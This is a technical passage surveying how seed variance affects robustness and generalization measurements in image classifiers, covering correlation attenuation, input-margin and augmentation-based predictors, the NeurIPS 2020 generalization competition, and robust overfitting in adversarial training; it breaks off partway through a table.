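Accuracy on corrupted data varies more across seeds than clean accuracy does. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports results for 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different seeds. Their clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, the standard deviation was 2.4 points for pixelation, 0.8 for contrast, 0.7 for motion blur and 0.3 for brightness. Independent errors on 50,000 images could explain at most 0.18 points of the spread for pixelation. Clean accuracy did not predict which seeds did well on corrupted images, since the 95% intervals for all the correlations included zero.

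These figures are for single corruptions, and an average over many corruptions will usually vary less. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports such averages for a method that selects and varies a network's first-layer filters early in training. Across eight seeds, ResNet-18 networks scored between 34.2% and 37.6% on ImageNet-C, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points.

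Yang and colleagues call this variance minimal. All eight networks beat the baseline of 32.9%, which supports the paper's main claim. But the researchers also chose among six ways of altering the filters, and the scores for these on ImageNet-C ranged only from 34.9% to 35.6%, so a new seed could easily reorder them.

Variance also increases on other kinds of unfamiliar images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on the validation images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes.

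The published spreads in robust accuracy across seeds are fairly small, but they come from networks trained to resist attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports results for four training methods, with three seeds each, against an attack that may change only 20 pixels. The methods' mean robust accuracies ranged from 61.2% to 65.5%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, CW and AutoAttack as fairly stable over five seeds. For a network with 80% clean accuracy, a change of 0.7 points in robust accuracy changes the attack success rate by about 0.9 points. Ordinarily trained networks may vary more, as they did in certified robustness on MNIST.

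Attacks also involve random choices, such as where to start the search. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four fixed networks, and each network's robust accuracy was nearly the same every time. So with a strong attack, training is probably a larger source of noise than the attack itself.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Seed variance can hide a relationship between a measure and an outcome. For training setting $i$ and seed $s$, we can write the measure as $a_i + e_{is}$ and the outcome as $b_i + f_{is}$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the averages over all possible seeds and $e_{is}$ and $f_{is}$ are the deviations due to seed $s$. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* uses the same model, in which the deviations are independent of each other and of $a_i$ and $b_i$.

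Averaging over $k$ seeds leaves $a_i$ and $b_i$ unchanged and divides the variance of the deviations by $k$. Independent deviations add nothing to the covariance between measure and outcome, but they do add to the variances in the denominator of the correlation:

$$r_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(a,b)}{\sqrt{(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/k)(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_f^2/k)}} = \rho\sqrt{R_x R_y}, \qquad R_x = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/k},$$

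where $\rho$ is the true correlation between $a$ and $b$. $R_x$ is the reliability of the measure, the share of its variance that comes from differences between settings, and $R_y$ is the same for the outcome. *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits this attenuation formula to Spearman. Psychologists use it for people who take imperfect tests. Here a training setting takes the place of a person, and each seed is another attempt at the test.

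Suppose the true correlation between the measure and the outcome is 0.8, and that seeds add as much variance to each as the settings do. The last column shows the correlation converted to Kendall's tau, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

| Seeds per setting | Reliability | Observed correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
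| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

*Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* shows a similar loss in a simulation of 200 people, where adding measurement error reduced the correlation between scores on two tasks from 0.71 to 0.41.

Seed noise matters most when researchers compare similar settings, such as networks that differ only slightly in width. If the settings' generalization gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points and seeds add 0.3, the reliability of the outcome is 0.98 and averaging over seeds improves it little. If settings differ by 1 point on ImageNet-C and seeds add another point, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, reliability is only 0.5.

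Noise can also rank measures in the wrong order. Suppose measure A has a true correlation of 0.8 with a noise-free outcome but a reliability of 0.5, while measure B has a true correlation of 0.6 and no noise. With one seed, A's observed correlation is 0.57, below B's 0.60. Averaging over five seeds raises A's to 0.73, above B's.

The assumption of independent deviations may fail, because researchers compute the measure and the outcome on the same network. If $\rho_e$ is the correlation between the two deviations, the formula becomes

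$$r_{\text{obs}} = \rho\sqrt{R_xR_y} + \rho_e\sqrt{(1-R_x)(1-R_y)}.$$

If a measure tracks differences between seeds as well as differences between settings, both correlations are 0.8. The overall correlation with one seed per setting is then 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, and averaging over seeds doesn't change it. A measure can track seed differences this well only when the networks really differ, as they do in certified robustness on MNIST. Most of the seed variance in clean accuracy comes from which networks happen to suit a particular test set, which a measure computed on training data can't predict.

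### Early evidence for averaging

Zahavy, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms*, proposed measuring the robustness of a training algorithm by averaging over the networks it produces. They estimate how much the loss on a training image can change under a small perturbation, take the largest change over the training images, and average over $T$ networks:

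$$\bar{\epsilon}_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i \big|\ell_t(s_i) - \ell_t(s_i + \Delta s_i)\big|.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss of network $t$, $s_i$ is a training image, and $\Delta s_i$ is a perturbation in the direction of the loss gradient. A lower value means more robustness. They also proved a bound on the generalization gap that depends on the average robustness, so an algorithm can generalize well even if some of the networks it trains are fragile. The bound is loose, and they say they did not intend it as a tight guarantee.

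Zahavy and colleagues trained networks with three fully connected layers on MNIST, choosing the width and learning rate at random. They compared the robustness measure's correlation with test error for one network and for an average of five. The correlation rose from 0.836 to 0.861 for SGD, and from 0.852 to 0.857 for SGD with adversarial training. For Bayes-by-backprop, which learns a probability distribution over the weights, it rose from 0.637 to 0.736, and with adversarial training from 0.842 to 0.903.

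All four changes are in the direction the attenuation formula predicts, but the evidence for repeating training is weak. The two larger gains come from Bayes-by-backprop, where the researchers drew five networks from the distribution learned in a single training run. Only the SGD results come from separate runs with different seeds, and those gains are just 0.025 and 0.005. For these small MNIST classifiers, one network was evidently almost as informative as five.

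### Measures that need several runs

Some measures treat the differences between runs as the quantity of interest. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* defines two, both based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between output probabilities:

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(f_{\theta}(x)\,\|\,f_{\theta'}(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{S} = \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(\bar{f}_{Z}(x)\,\|\,\bar{f}_{Z'}(x)\big).$$

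Inconsistency, $\mathcal{C}$, compares two networks $\theta$ and $\theta'$ trained on the same data with different seeds. Instability, $\mathcal{S}$, compares the average output $\bar{f}_Z$ of networks trained on dataset $Z$ with the average output $\bar{f}_{Z'}$ of networks trained on a second dataset $Z'$ from the same source. Both measures require images the networks did not see in training, but no labels. The reason for using them is a proven bound on the generalization gap that grows with their sum. The bound also contains a term for how strongly the weights depend on the training data, which nobody can estimate well for deep networks.

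To estimate both measures for one training setting, the researchers trained 32 networks for CIFAR, eight on each of four separate datasets, and 16 for ImageNet, four on each of four datasets. Each training set had to be small, with 4,000 images for CIFAR and 120,000 for ImageNet. The sum of the two measures predicted the gap well only when the weights had settled by the end of training, either because the learning rate fell to zero or because the weights were averaged over many steps. Otherwise, higher learning rates increased inconsistency without a matching increase in the gap.

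Where the weights had settled, inconsistency alone was almost as good as the sum. Measuring inconsistency takes only one dataset, so the researchers could use larger training sets and compare it with sharpness in ten combinations of data, architecture and training method. In each combination, they scaled the gaps to a standard deviation of 1, fitted a line to all networks but one, and used it to predict the gap of the remaining network. The average error ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 for inconsistency, from 0.21 to 0.98 for a worst-case sharpness measure, and from 0.50 to 1.00 for the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Inconsistency had the lowest error in all ten combinations. When the researchers computed sharpness on extra labelled images instead of the training set, sharpness beat inconsistency in two combinations.

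This comparison probably overstates how well inconsistency would predict the gap of a new training setting. Each combination contained only 16 to 20 networks, four from each training method, so leaving out one network still left three trained by the same method in the data used to fit the line. Some of the methods also penalized inconsistency or sharpness directly, which is useful for testing an intervention but does not represent the variety of ordinary training.

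### What averaging cannot fix

Averaging over seeds does not remove the effect of a common cause such as batch size. Using more seeds makes the misleading correlation stronger. In the worked example above, the correlation would rise from 0.40 to 0.73 even if it came entirely from batch size.

Averaging over seeds also does not correct for a weak attack or an unrepresentative test set. If an attack fails because the gradients round to zero, it will probably fail for every seed, and the average will be a precise estimate of a robust accuracy that is too high. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between networks, but all settings are still tested on the same images, which may favor some settings over others.

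Averaging also hides real differences between networks. Le and Cao's average of 54.3% on MNIST describes the training setting, but the ten networks ranged over 83 percentage points, and a user will deploy only one of them. Someone choosing among finished networks needs the correlation across single networks, even if noise makes it lower. An average over seeds is more useful for choosing a training setting or testing a theory about its effects.

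Jordan's experiments suggest that using the same seeds in every setting, as one sharpness study discussed later does, has a limited ability to cancel noise. They confirm an earlier finding that the variance comes from extreme sensitivity to initial conditions, so even a tiny change in the starting weights can produce nearly the full variation between runs. Changing a hyperparameter would probably disturb training at least as much.

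### More seeds or more settings

If the total number of networks is fixed, using more seeds per setting means testing fewer settings. Suppose we can train 1,000 networks, the true correlation is 0.8, and the variances are equal, as before. The table shows how precisely three designs would estimate the correlation.

| Design | Expected observed correlation | 95% interval | Interval after correcting for noise |
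|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 settings, 1 seed | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.69 to 0.90 |
| 200 settings, 5 seeds | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.88 |
| 100 settings, 10 seeds | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.89 |

In the last column, we divide by the reliability, which recovers the true correlation if we know the reliability exactly. The three designs are then about equally precise. But with only one seed per setting, we can't estimate the reliability or tell whether 0.40 reflects a poor measure or a noisy experiment. Training at least some settings twice would give an estimate.

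For detecting whether any correlation exists, more settings are often better. *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that adding subjects can compensate for low reliability in a significance test. If seed variance is $v$ times the variance between settings, for both measure and outcome, the strength of the evidence for a weak correlation is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{k+v},$$

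which is highest at $k = v$. One seed is therefore enough when seeds add no more variance than the settings do. For certified robustness on MNIST, if settings differed by 10 points and seeds by 28.9, the best choice would be about eight seeds, provided the measure was equally noisy.

Training at more settings can also cover more hyperparameters, which helps rule out common causes in a way that adding seeds cannot. But a study that looks for individual failures of a measure needs repeated runs. Dziugaite and colleagues used ten seeds per setting alongside their noise filter, because they could not tell from a single pair of networks whether a measure consistently predicts the wrong direction of change.

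Researchers may be able to estimate the noise from a single training run, which would take less compute than repeated training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes an experiment with ten language models that differed in initial weights and data order. Across benchmarks, the variation in scores between the last few saved versions of a single run closely tracked the variation from new initial weights ($R^2$ = 0.82) and from new data orders ($R^2$ = 0.86). If the same held for image classifiers, researchers could use one run to identify the outcomes that most need extra seeds. They would first have to check this for certified and corrupted-data accuracy, where networks with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly.

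## Robustness to input changes as a predictor of the generalization gap

A network whose output changes little when an image changes might also do well on new images, since these differ from the training images. This depends on which changes are tested, because a network can be steady under some changes and not others, and the tested changes may not resemble the differences between training and test images. Since 2018, researchers have tried adding random noise, flipping and cropping images, blending two images, measuring the smallest change that causes an error, and removing weights from the network.

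### The Jacobian norm in fully connected networks

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained 335,671 networks on 24-by-24-pixel crops of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks are all fully connected, meaning every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, and have 2 to 65 layers with up to 65,536 units each. The researchers also varied the activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and scale of the initial weights, and trained some networks on random labels. They usually averaged results over eight seeds. Their main comparison includes only the 2,160 CIFAR-10 settings and 2,097 CIFAR-100 settings whose networks fitted the training data perfectly or almost perfectly.

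Their Jacobian contains the slopes of the class probabilities rather than of the scores, and they take its Frobenius norm. If random noise $\Delta x$ with variance $\epsilon$ alters every pixel, the expected change in the probabilities $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x) - p(x + \Delta x)\|^2 \approx \epsilon\,\|J(x)\|_F^2 .$$

The norm therefore describes sensitivity to a typical small change, whereas an attack looks for the worst one.

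Novak and colleagues compared a network's sensitivity near the training data with its sensitivity elsewhere. They trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm along elliptical paths through the space of possible images. Some paths passed through three training digits and others were random. The norm dropped sharply near the training digits and stayed about the same along the random paths. Between digits, it was higher on paths that joined different classes than on paths within one class. A measure that covers all possible inputs, such as a global Lipschitz constant, therefore mostly describes the network's behaviour on images it will never receive in practice.

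Novak and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in one choice: correct or random labels, augmentation or none, ReLU or another activation function, and small batches or the full training set. Each change that narrowed the generalization gap also tended to lower the Jacobian norm. Across all settings, a higher norm went with a larger gap on every dataset. They show this relationship in scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, so we cannot compare it directly with the tau of 0.384 for the input-gradient norm in the 2019 grid. Their other measure counts how many units switch on or off as an image shifts sideways. This count did not track the gap across networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units to switch.

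The Jacobian result has two limitations as evidence about steadiness. Novak and colleagues computed the norm on test images, which generalization measures are not normally allowed to use, although they did not use the labels. Like the input-gradient norm, it also depends on confidence. If the correct class has probability $p$ and the other $n-1$ classes share the rest equally, they show that the norm is roughly proportional to

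$$(1-p)\sqrt{n^2p^2 + n - 2}.$$

With ten classes, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 shrinks this factor about 28-fold, even if the slopes of the scores stay the same. The Jacobian of the scores, which lacks this factor, predicted test performance less well. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how confident the networks are on test images. Confidence also makes the norm a less reliable sign of whether a single image is misclassified. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, as expected when a network is confidently wrong.

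### The 2020 competition

The NeurIPS 2020 competition on predicting generalization gave researchers a shared collection of 550 trained networks in eight sets. Jiang and colleagues trained each set on one image dataset and varied hyperparameters such as depth, dropout, weight decay and batch size. The networks are convolutional and have no shortcut connections. Each hyperparameter setting has only one network, so the results don't average out the noise from random seeds. Training accuracy was close to 100% throughout, so ranking the networks by generalization gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

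Entrants submitted code that received a trained network and its training images and returned one number. During development, the code had about five minutes per network. Entrants could download sets 1 and 2 and see their scores on sets 4 and 5, but only sets 6 to 9 decided the winner. (There is no set 3.) The organizers removed dropout layers from the networks and did not reveal the optimizer, so the code could not read these choices directly.

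A measure's score is its result on the conditional mutual information test from the 2019 grid, averaged over the sets. Published scores are usually multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect prediction. In the simplest case, where increases and decreases are equally common, a score of 23 corresponds to ordering about 77% of pairs correctly. The test keeps the lowest score across the choices of which hyperparameters to hold fixed, so a measure can score zero on a set and still correlate with the gap when all the set's networks are pooled.

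### Altered and blended training images

The runner-up, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), tested how networks respond to common alterations of their training images in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. They flipped and cropped the images, changed their brightness and saturation, erased patches, and applied a filter that keeps only edges. If the predicted class stayed the same, the penalty was the change in that class's probability. If the class changed, the penalty was a fixed number, from 1 for a change in brightness to 12 for a flip combined with higher saturation. A larger total penalty predicts a larger generalization gap.

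This measure had a public score of 41.8 but scored only 10.6 on the final sets. Aithal and colleagues chose the penalties by trial and error, which may have fitted them too closely to the public networks. The networks in three of the four final sets had also already been trained on altered images, through augmentation. Some alterations don't suit every dataset. Flipping works for pictures of cats, but one of the public sets contains house numbers, and a flipped 2 is no longer a proper 2.

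Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, won with a different alteration. They averaged two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and counted how often the network misclassified the blend. A blend moves an image towards another real example, so it is more likely to resemble what the network has learned from. They multiplied this error by the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class's activations inside the network with the distance between classes. The product averaged 22.9 on the final sets, while the plain loss on augmented images scored only 1.5 on set 1 and 6.6 on set 2.

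Scores on the development sets were a poor guide to scores on the final ones. Margins measured on blended images scored 47.3, 43.2 and 34.6 on sets 2, 4 and 5, well above the winning measure's 32.1, 31.8 and 15.9, but averaged only 13.9 on the final sets. Computing the Davies–Bouldin index on a layer chosen to suit set 1 raised its score there from 1.8 to 25.2. With so many possible choices, a high score on a set used for tuning is weak evidence that a measure will do well on other sets.

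### Perturbation response curves

Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, measured accuracy at many strengths of blending instead of one. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 for the original image to 1 for the strongest blend, and let $A(\alpha)$ be the accuracy on training images altered by that amount. They add up the area under this curve from 0 to each $\alpha$, plot the running total, and compare it with that of an ideal network whose accuracy never falls. Their Gi-score, named after the Gini coefficient of income inequality, is the area between the two running totals divided by the area under the ideal one. This simplifies to

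$$\text{Gi} = 2\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,\big(1 - A(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The score is thus a weighted average of the error, with the most weight on errors caused by slight changes. Suppose two networks end at 60% accuracy under the strongest blend. One declines steadily from 100%, which gives a Gi-score of 0.13. The other drops to 60% by the halfway point and stays there, which gives 0.23. They would score equally if tested only on the strongest blend. Schiff and colleagues found real pairs like this, in which the network whose accuracy dropped sooner had the larger generalization gap.

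Over all eight sets, the Gi-score for blends within a class averaged 21.41, compared with 17.48 for accuracy on the strongest blend alone and 21.43 for the winning entry. Combining the Gi-score with accuracy on the strongest blend raised the average to 23.62. The formula for this combination comes from the whole set of networks, so it cannot score a network in isolation. Schiff and colleagues also tried blends between classes, blends inside the network and another summary of the curve, and different versions did best on different sets. A two-point lead for the best of many versions may not carry over to new networks.

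They also trained their own VGG and residual networks to see whether the Gi-score predicts performance on rotated, shifted or recoloured test images. They computed the score on training images with the same kind of alteration. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the Gi-score was a better predictor than either accuracy on the altered training images or average accuracy along the curve. For residual networks on rotated CIFAR-10 images, it scored 41.5, and the two simpler measures scored about 28.

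But a common cause, the amount of augmentation in training, could explain much of this success. Schiff and colleagues trained every network in three versions: without the alteration, with up to half its range, and with the full range. Training on rotated images makes a network more accurate on rotated training and test images. The scoring held depth, learning rate, batch size and batch normalization fixed, but not the amount of augmentation, so a measure could do well just by reflecting how much augmentation each network had received.

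### Distance to the boundary

The input-space margin is the most direct measure of steadiness, but it turned out to predict generalization poorly. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, averaged it over up to 5,000 training images per network and compared it with test accuracy in the competition's eight sets. With the fast estimate based on the gradient, Kendall's tau averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.14 to 0.68. With a more exact search for the boundary, it averaged only 0.09. The problem is therefore unlikely to be that the estimate is too crude. (The two negative values under the fast estimate are small enough that they may be chance.)

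One explanation is that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction where real images do not vary. For example, the border pixels of MNIST digits are always black. An attack can change those pixels to alter a network's output, even though test digits never differ from training digits there.

Mouton and colleagues therefore restricted the search to directions in which the training images vary most. They found these with principal component analysis, which lists directions in order of how much of the variation they account for, and kept only three to eight per dataset. With the rows of a matrix $P$ as these directions, the fast estimate of the distance between classes $i$ and $j$ becomes

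$$d(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\big\|\big[\nabla_x f_i(x) - \nabla_x f_j(x)\big]P^T\big\|_2}.$$

In the two-pixel example network, the boundary is 0.83 away from the image, or 1.5 if only the first pixel may change. The final measure repeats this calculation in small steps towards the boundary, keeping every pixel within the range allowed in real images.

The restriction raised the average tau from 0.24 to 0.66. Using directions with less variation instead weakened the correlation and made it negative on set 1. The researchers did no tuning on the final four sets, so their result there is more convincing than the development scores of other measures. The table compares the measures on the competition's score.

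| Set | Architecture and images | Winning entry | Gi-score | Gi-score with strongest blend | Input margin | Restricted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 39.4 |
| 2 | Network-in-network, SVHN | 32.1 | 41.8 | 38.1 | 6.1 | 51.1 |
| 4 | Convolutional with batch normalization, CINIC-10 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| 5 | The same without batch normalization | 15.9 | 11.5 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
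| 6 | Network-in-network, flowers | 44.0 | 42.4 | 40.1 | 0.6 | 30.5 |
| 7 | Network-in-network, pets | 12.6 | 16.2 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| 8 | VGG-like, FashionMNIST | 9.2 | 5.1 | 10.3 | 0.7 | 13.5 |
| 9 | Network-in-network, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 25.9 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 0.3 | 51.5 |
| | Average of sets 6 to 9 | 22.9 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 27.0 |

The restricted margin has the highest average, but it is not the best on every set. On set 5, its tau was only 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary input margin and 0.54 for a margin measured at the first hidden layer. Its relationship to test accuracy also varied with depth. In set 1, networks with two convolutional layers followed a different trend from those with six, so the same margin corresponded to different test accuracies. Mouton and colleagues saw this to some degree in five of the eight sets.

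In a 2024 dissertation, Mouton extends the analysis to networks trained on noisy data and finds that different kinds of noise can affect the margin very differently. Mouton also concludes that a large margin, whether in the input or in hidden layers, often does not correlate strongly with test error, though the restricted margin was still generally more predictive than other margin measures.

### Robustness to pruning

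Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero and leaves the image unchanged. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) removed the smallest weights from a trained network until its training loss had risen by 10%. Their measure, prunability, is the share of weights that remains at that point. A low value should predict a small generalization gap. The theoretical motivation is a PAC-Bayes bound for networks with randomly removed weights, which gets tighter as the share that can be removed grows.

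On 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, prunability had a tau of 0.65, compared with 0.43 for robustness to random noise in the weights. But its granulated coefficient was only 0.22, and most of that came from one hyperparameter:

| Hyperparameter that varies | Prunability | Hidden-layer margins |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 | 0.11 |
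| Weight decay | −0.00 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Without dropout, the average for prunability would be about 0.10. Dropout plausibly both makes a network more tolerant of missing weights and narrows the generalization gap, which would produce the correlation even if tolerance to pruning had no effect on the gap. The hidden-layer margins did better overall, with a tau of 0.81, but they had the advantage of a regression that combines several statistics from each layer. The sum of training losses over the whole run, which requires no perturbation, also had a higher tau (0.71) than prunability.

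Kuhn and colleagues also tested networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, where test loss falls, rises and falls again as the networks grow. Prunability followed this pattern better than the other measures, with a tau of 0.36 for test loss. For test error, its tau was only 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the hidden-layer margins.

### Steady networks that do not generalize better

The poor results for the ordinary input margin count against the general claim that networks that are robust to input changes generalize better. Attack success depends on the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction, and on most of the competition's sets that distance was a weak predictor of test accuracy. Measures that stay close to real images did better, but this may be only because blends of training images work as substitute test images. Mouton and colleagues describe a method that goes further, using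 a separate image generator to produce an artificial test set. Accuracy on that set predicts generalization very well but, as they point out, this does not link generalization to any property of the network.

In 2026, Le and Cao trained MNIST networks that had nearly equal test accuracy but very different certified robustness. Because they stopped training at a fixed accuracy, their results don't show how accuracy and robustness vary together across training settings. Sensitivity to small input changes may be more useful for predicting how much accuracy a network loses on corrupted images than for predicting the generalization gap, since the input-gradient norm, which measures this sensitivity, did well in Nakai and colleagues' selection test.

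The competition scores don't show that a measure can compare networks across datasets, because the scoring ranks networks only within each set and then averages the results. A measure could have completely different scales on flowers and house numbers without losing points, and the restricted margin uses different directions for each dataset. The competition does test whether the same procedure works repeatedly, and the results are uneven. Sets 1 and 9 both contain CIFAR-10 images, but the winning entry scored 0.0 on one and 25.9 on the other. The sets differ in architecture, augmentation and range of depths, and any of these could explain the difference in scores. Anyone using one of these measures would therefore need to check it on networks like their own, even if it has already worked on the same images.

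## Measures of robust overfitting tested on 1,344 networks

Networks trained to resist attacks usually resist them much better on their training images than on new ones. This difference is called the robust generalization gap. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested how well 17 measures predict the gap on 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The best predictor was how closely a network fits attacked training images. This result is hard to use because a network with no robustness also has no gap.

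### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Kim and colleagues used three versions of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. AT is the original PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES keeps the loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for how far an attack can change the output probabilities:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

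where $\beta$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies and also penalizes small margins between the probabilities.

Longer training rarely harms test accuracy in ordinary training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer adversarial training can raise the error on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, this error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on SVHN (where the error rose from 39.0% to 45.6%), CIFAR-100 (71.9% to 78.6%) and ImageNet (62.7% to 85.5%).

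The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the best point of the run. With early stopping, AT had an error of 42.3%, slightly better than the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. TRADES also overfits, and its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues let training continue. They also tried penalties on the weights, blended images and images with patches removed, but none of these did better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement, to 40.2%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is much milder at an attack budget of 2/255 than at the usual 8/255.

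More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that some gap is unavoidable when a network fits noisy labels. Suppose the noise in the labels has variance $\sigma^2$, so no function can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data. If a function has training error $\hat{R}_0$ and Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack of length $\rho$ can move its output by at most $L\rho$, and therefore

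$$\text{robust gap} \geq \sigma^2 - \Big(\sqrt{\hat{R}_0} + L\rho\Big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, a perfect fit and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.03. Lowering $L$ raises this minimum, which means a smoother function can have a larger gap. The inequality applies to squared error on a numerical output, so it does not transfer directly to image classifiers.

### Eight training choices

Kim and colleagues varied eight choices that people commonly make to improve robustness:

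| Choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet18, WRN28-10, WRN34-10 (the last two are wide residual networks) |
| Training method | Standard, AT, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps during training | 1, 10 |
| Optimizer | SGD, SGD with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 |
| Data augmentation | None, random crops and flips |
| Extra training images | No, yes |
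| Early stopping | No, yes |

AWP shifts the weights in a harmful direction before each update, so that training favours flat minima.

The three adversarial methods, with two step counts each, make six versions. Standard training, which involves no attack and so has no step count, makes a seventh. The total is 3 × 7 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,344, or one network per training setting, so seed noise can't be separated from the effects of the settings. *MAIR*, the public code library by Kim, Park and colleagues, saves both the last network of a run and the best one. A network with early stopping and its counterpart without it may therefore come from the same run, which would mean there were only 672 training runs.

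The outcome was the gap between training and test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. This gap ranged from 0 to about 70 percentage points. Some networks correctly classified every attacked training image, but none exceeded 65% accuracy on attacked test images. The researchers computed each measure on the full training set, then computed eight of them again on attacked copies of the same images.

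Unlike Jiang and colleagues in 2019, they did not stop training at a fixed loss, because TRADES and MART minimize different losses from AT. Training loss therefore varied widely and could predict the outcome by itself.

### Fixing one choice and varying the rest

Kim and colleagues started with the granulated coefficient, which compares networks that differ in only one choice. The result varied greatly from group to group. When only the number of attack steps changed, for example, the input-gradient norm had an average tau of −0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.78. They concluded that the gap is too sensitive to the training setting for this average to reveal the underlying trend.

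Part of this spread is simple arithmetic, however. With two possible step counts, each group contains two networks, and its tau can only be 1 or −1. An average of −0.62 means that 81% of the groups had −1 and 19% had 1, which always gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.62^2} = 0.78$. (For the other choices with two values, the published deviations are smaller than this rule gives, so some of those groups may have contained more than two networks.)

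Their alternative fixes one choice and lets the other seven vary:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{|\Theta_k|}\sum_{v \in \Theta_k} \tau(\text{networks with choice } k \text{ set to } v),$$

where $\Theta_k$ is the list of values for choice $k$. For architecture, one computes tau among the 448 ResNet18 networks, does the same for each of the two wide architectures, and averages the three results.

For example, suppose two ResNets have weight norms of 60 and 80 and gaps of 30 and 40 points, while two wide networks have norms of 150 and 180 and gaps of 10 and 20 points. Within each architecture, the larger norm goes with the larger gap, so tau is 1. But in all four pairs that mix architectures, the larger norm goes with the smaller gap, so tau for the pooled networks is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

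The product of Frobenius norms and the distance from initialization each had a tau of 0.18 across all networks. Within one architecture, tau rose to an average of 0.37 for the product of Frobenius norms and to 0.32 for distance from initialization. These two measures are therefore more useful for comparing networks of the same architecture. The product of spectral norms had no strong correlation under any condition.

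The new coefficient is useful for finding conditions under which a measure works, but it is weak evidence about causes. Seven choices still vary within each group, and any of them could affect both the measure and the gap. The coefficients' standard deviations are small mainly because each group contains hundreds of networks.

### Which measures predicted the gap

The table gives Kendall's tau for a selection of measures. The middle column includes only networks with an average cross-entropy of at most 1.5 on attacked training images. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability would have a cross-entropy of 2.30, so this limit removes the networks with little or no robustness. A positive number means that higher values of the measure go with a larger gap in the two gap columns, and with higher robust accuracy on test images in the last column.

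| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, robust networks | Robust test accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.58 |
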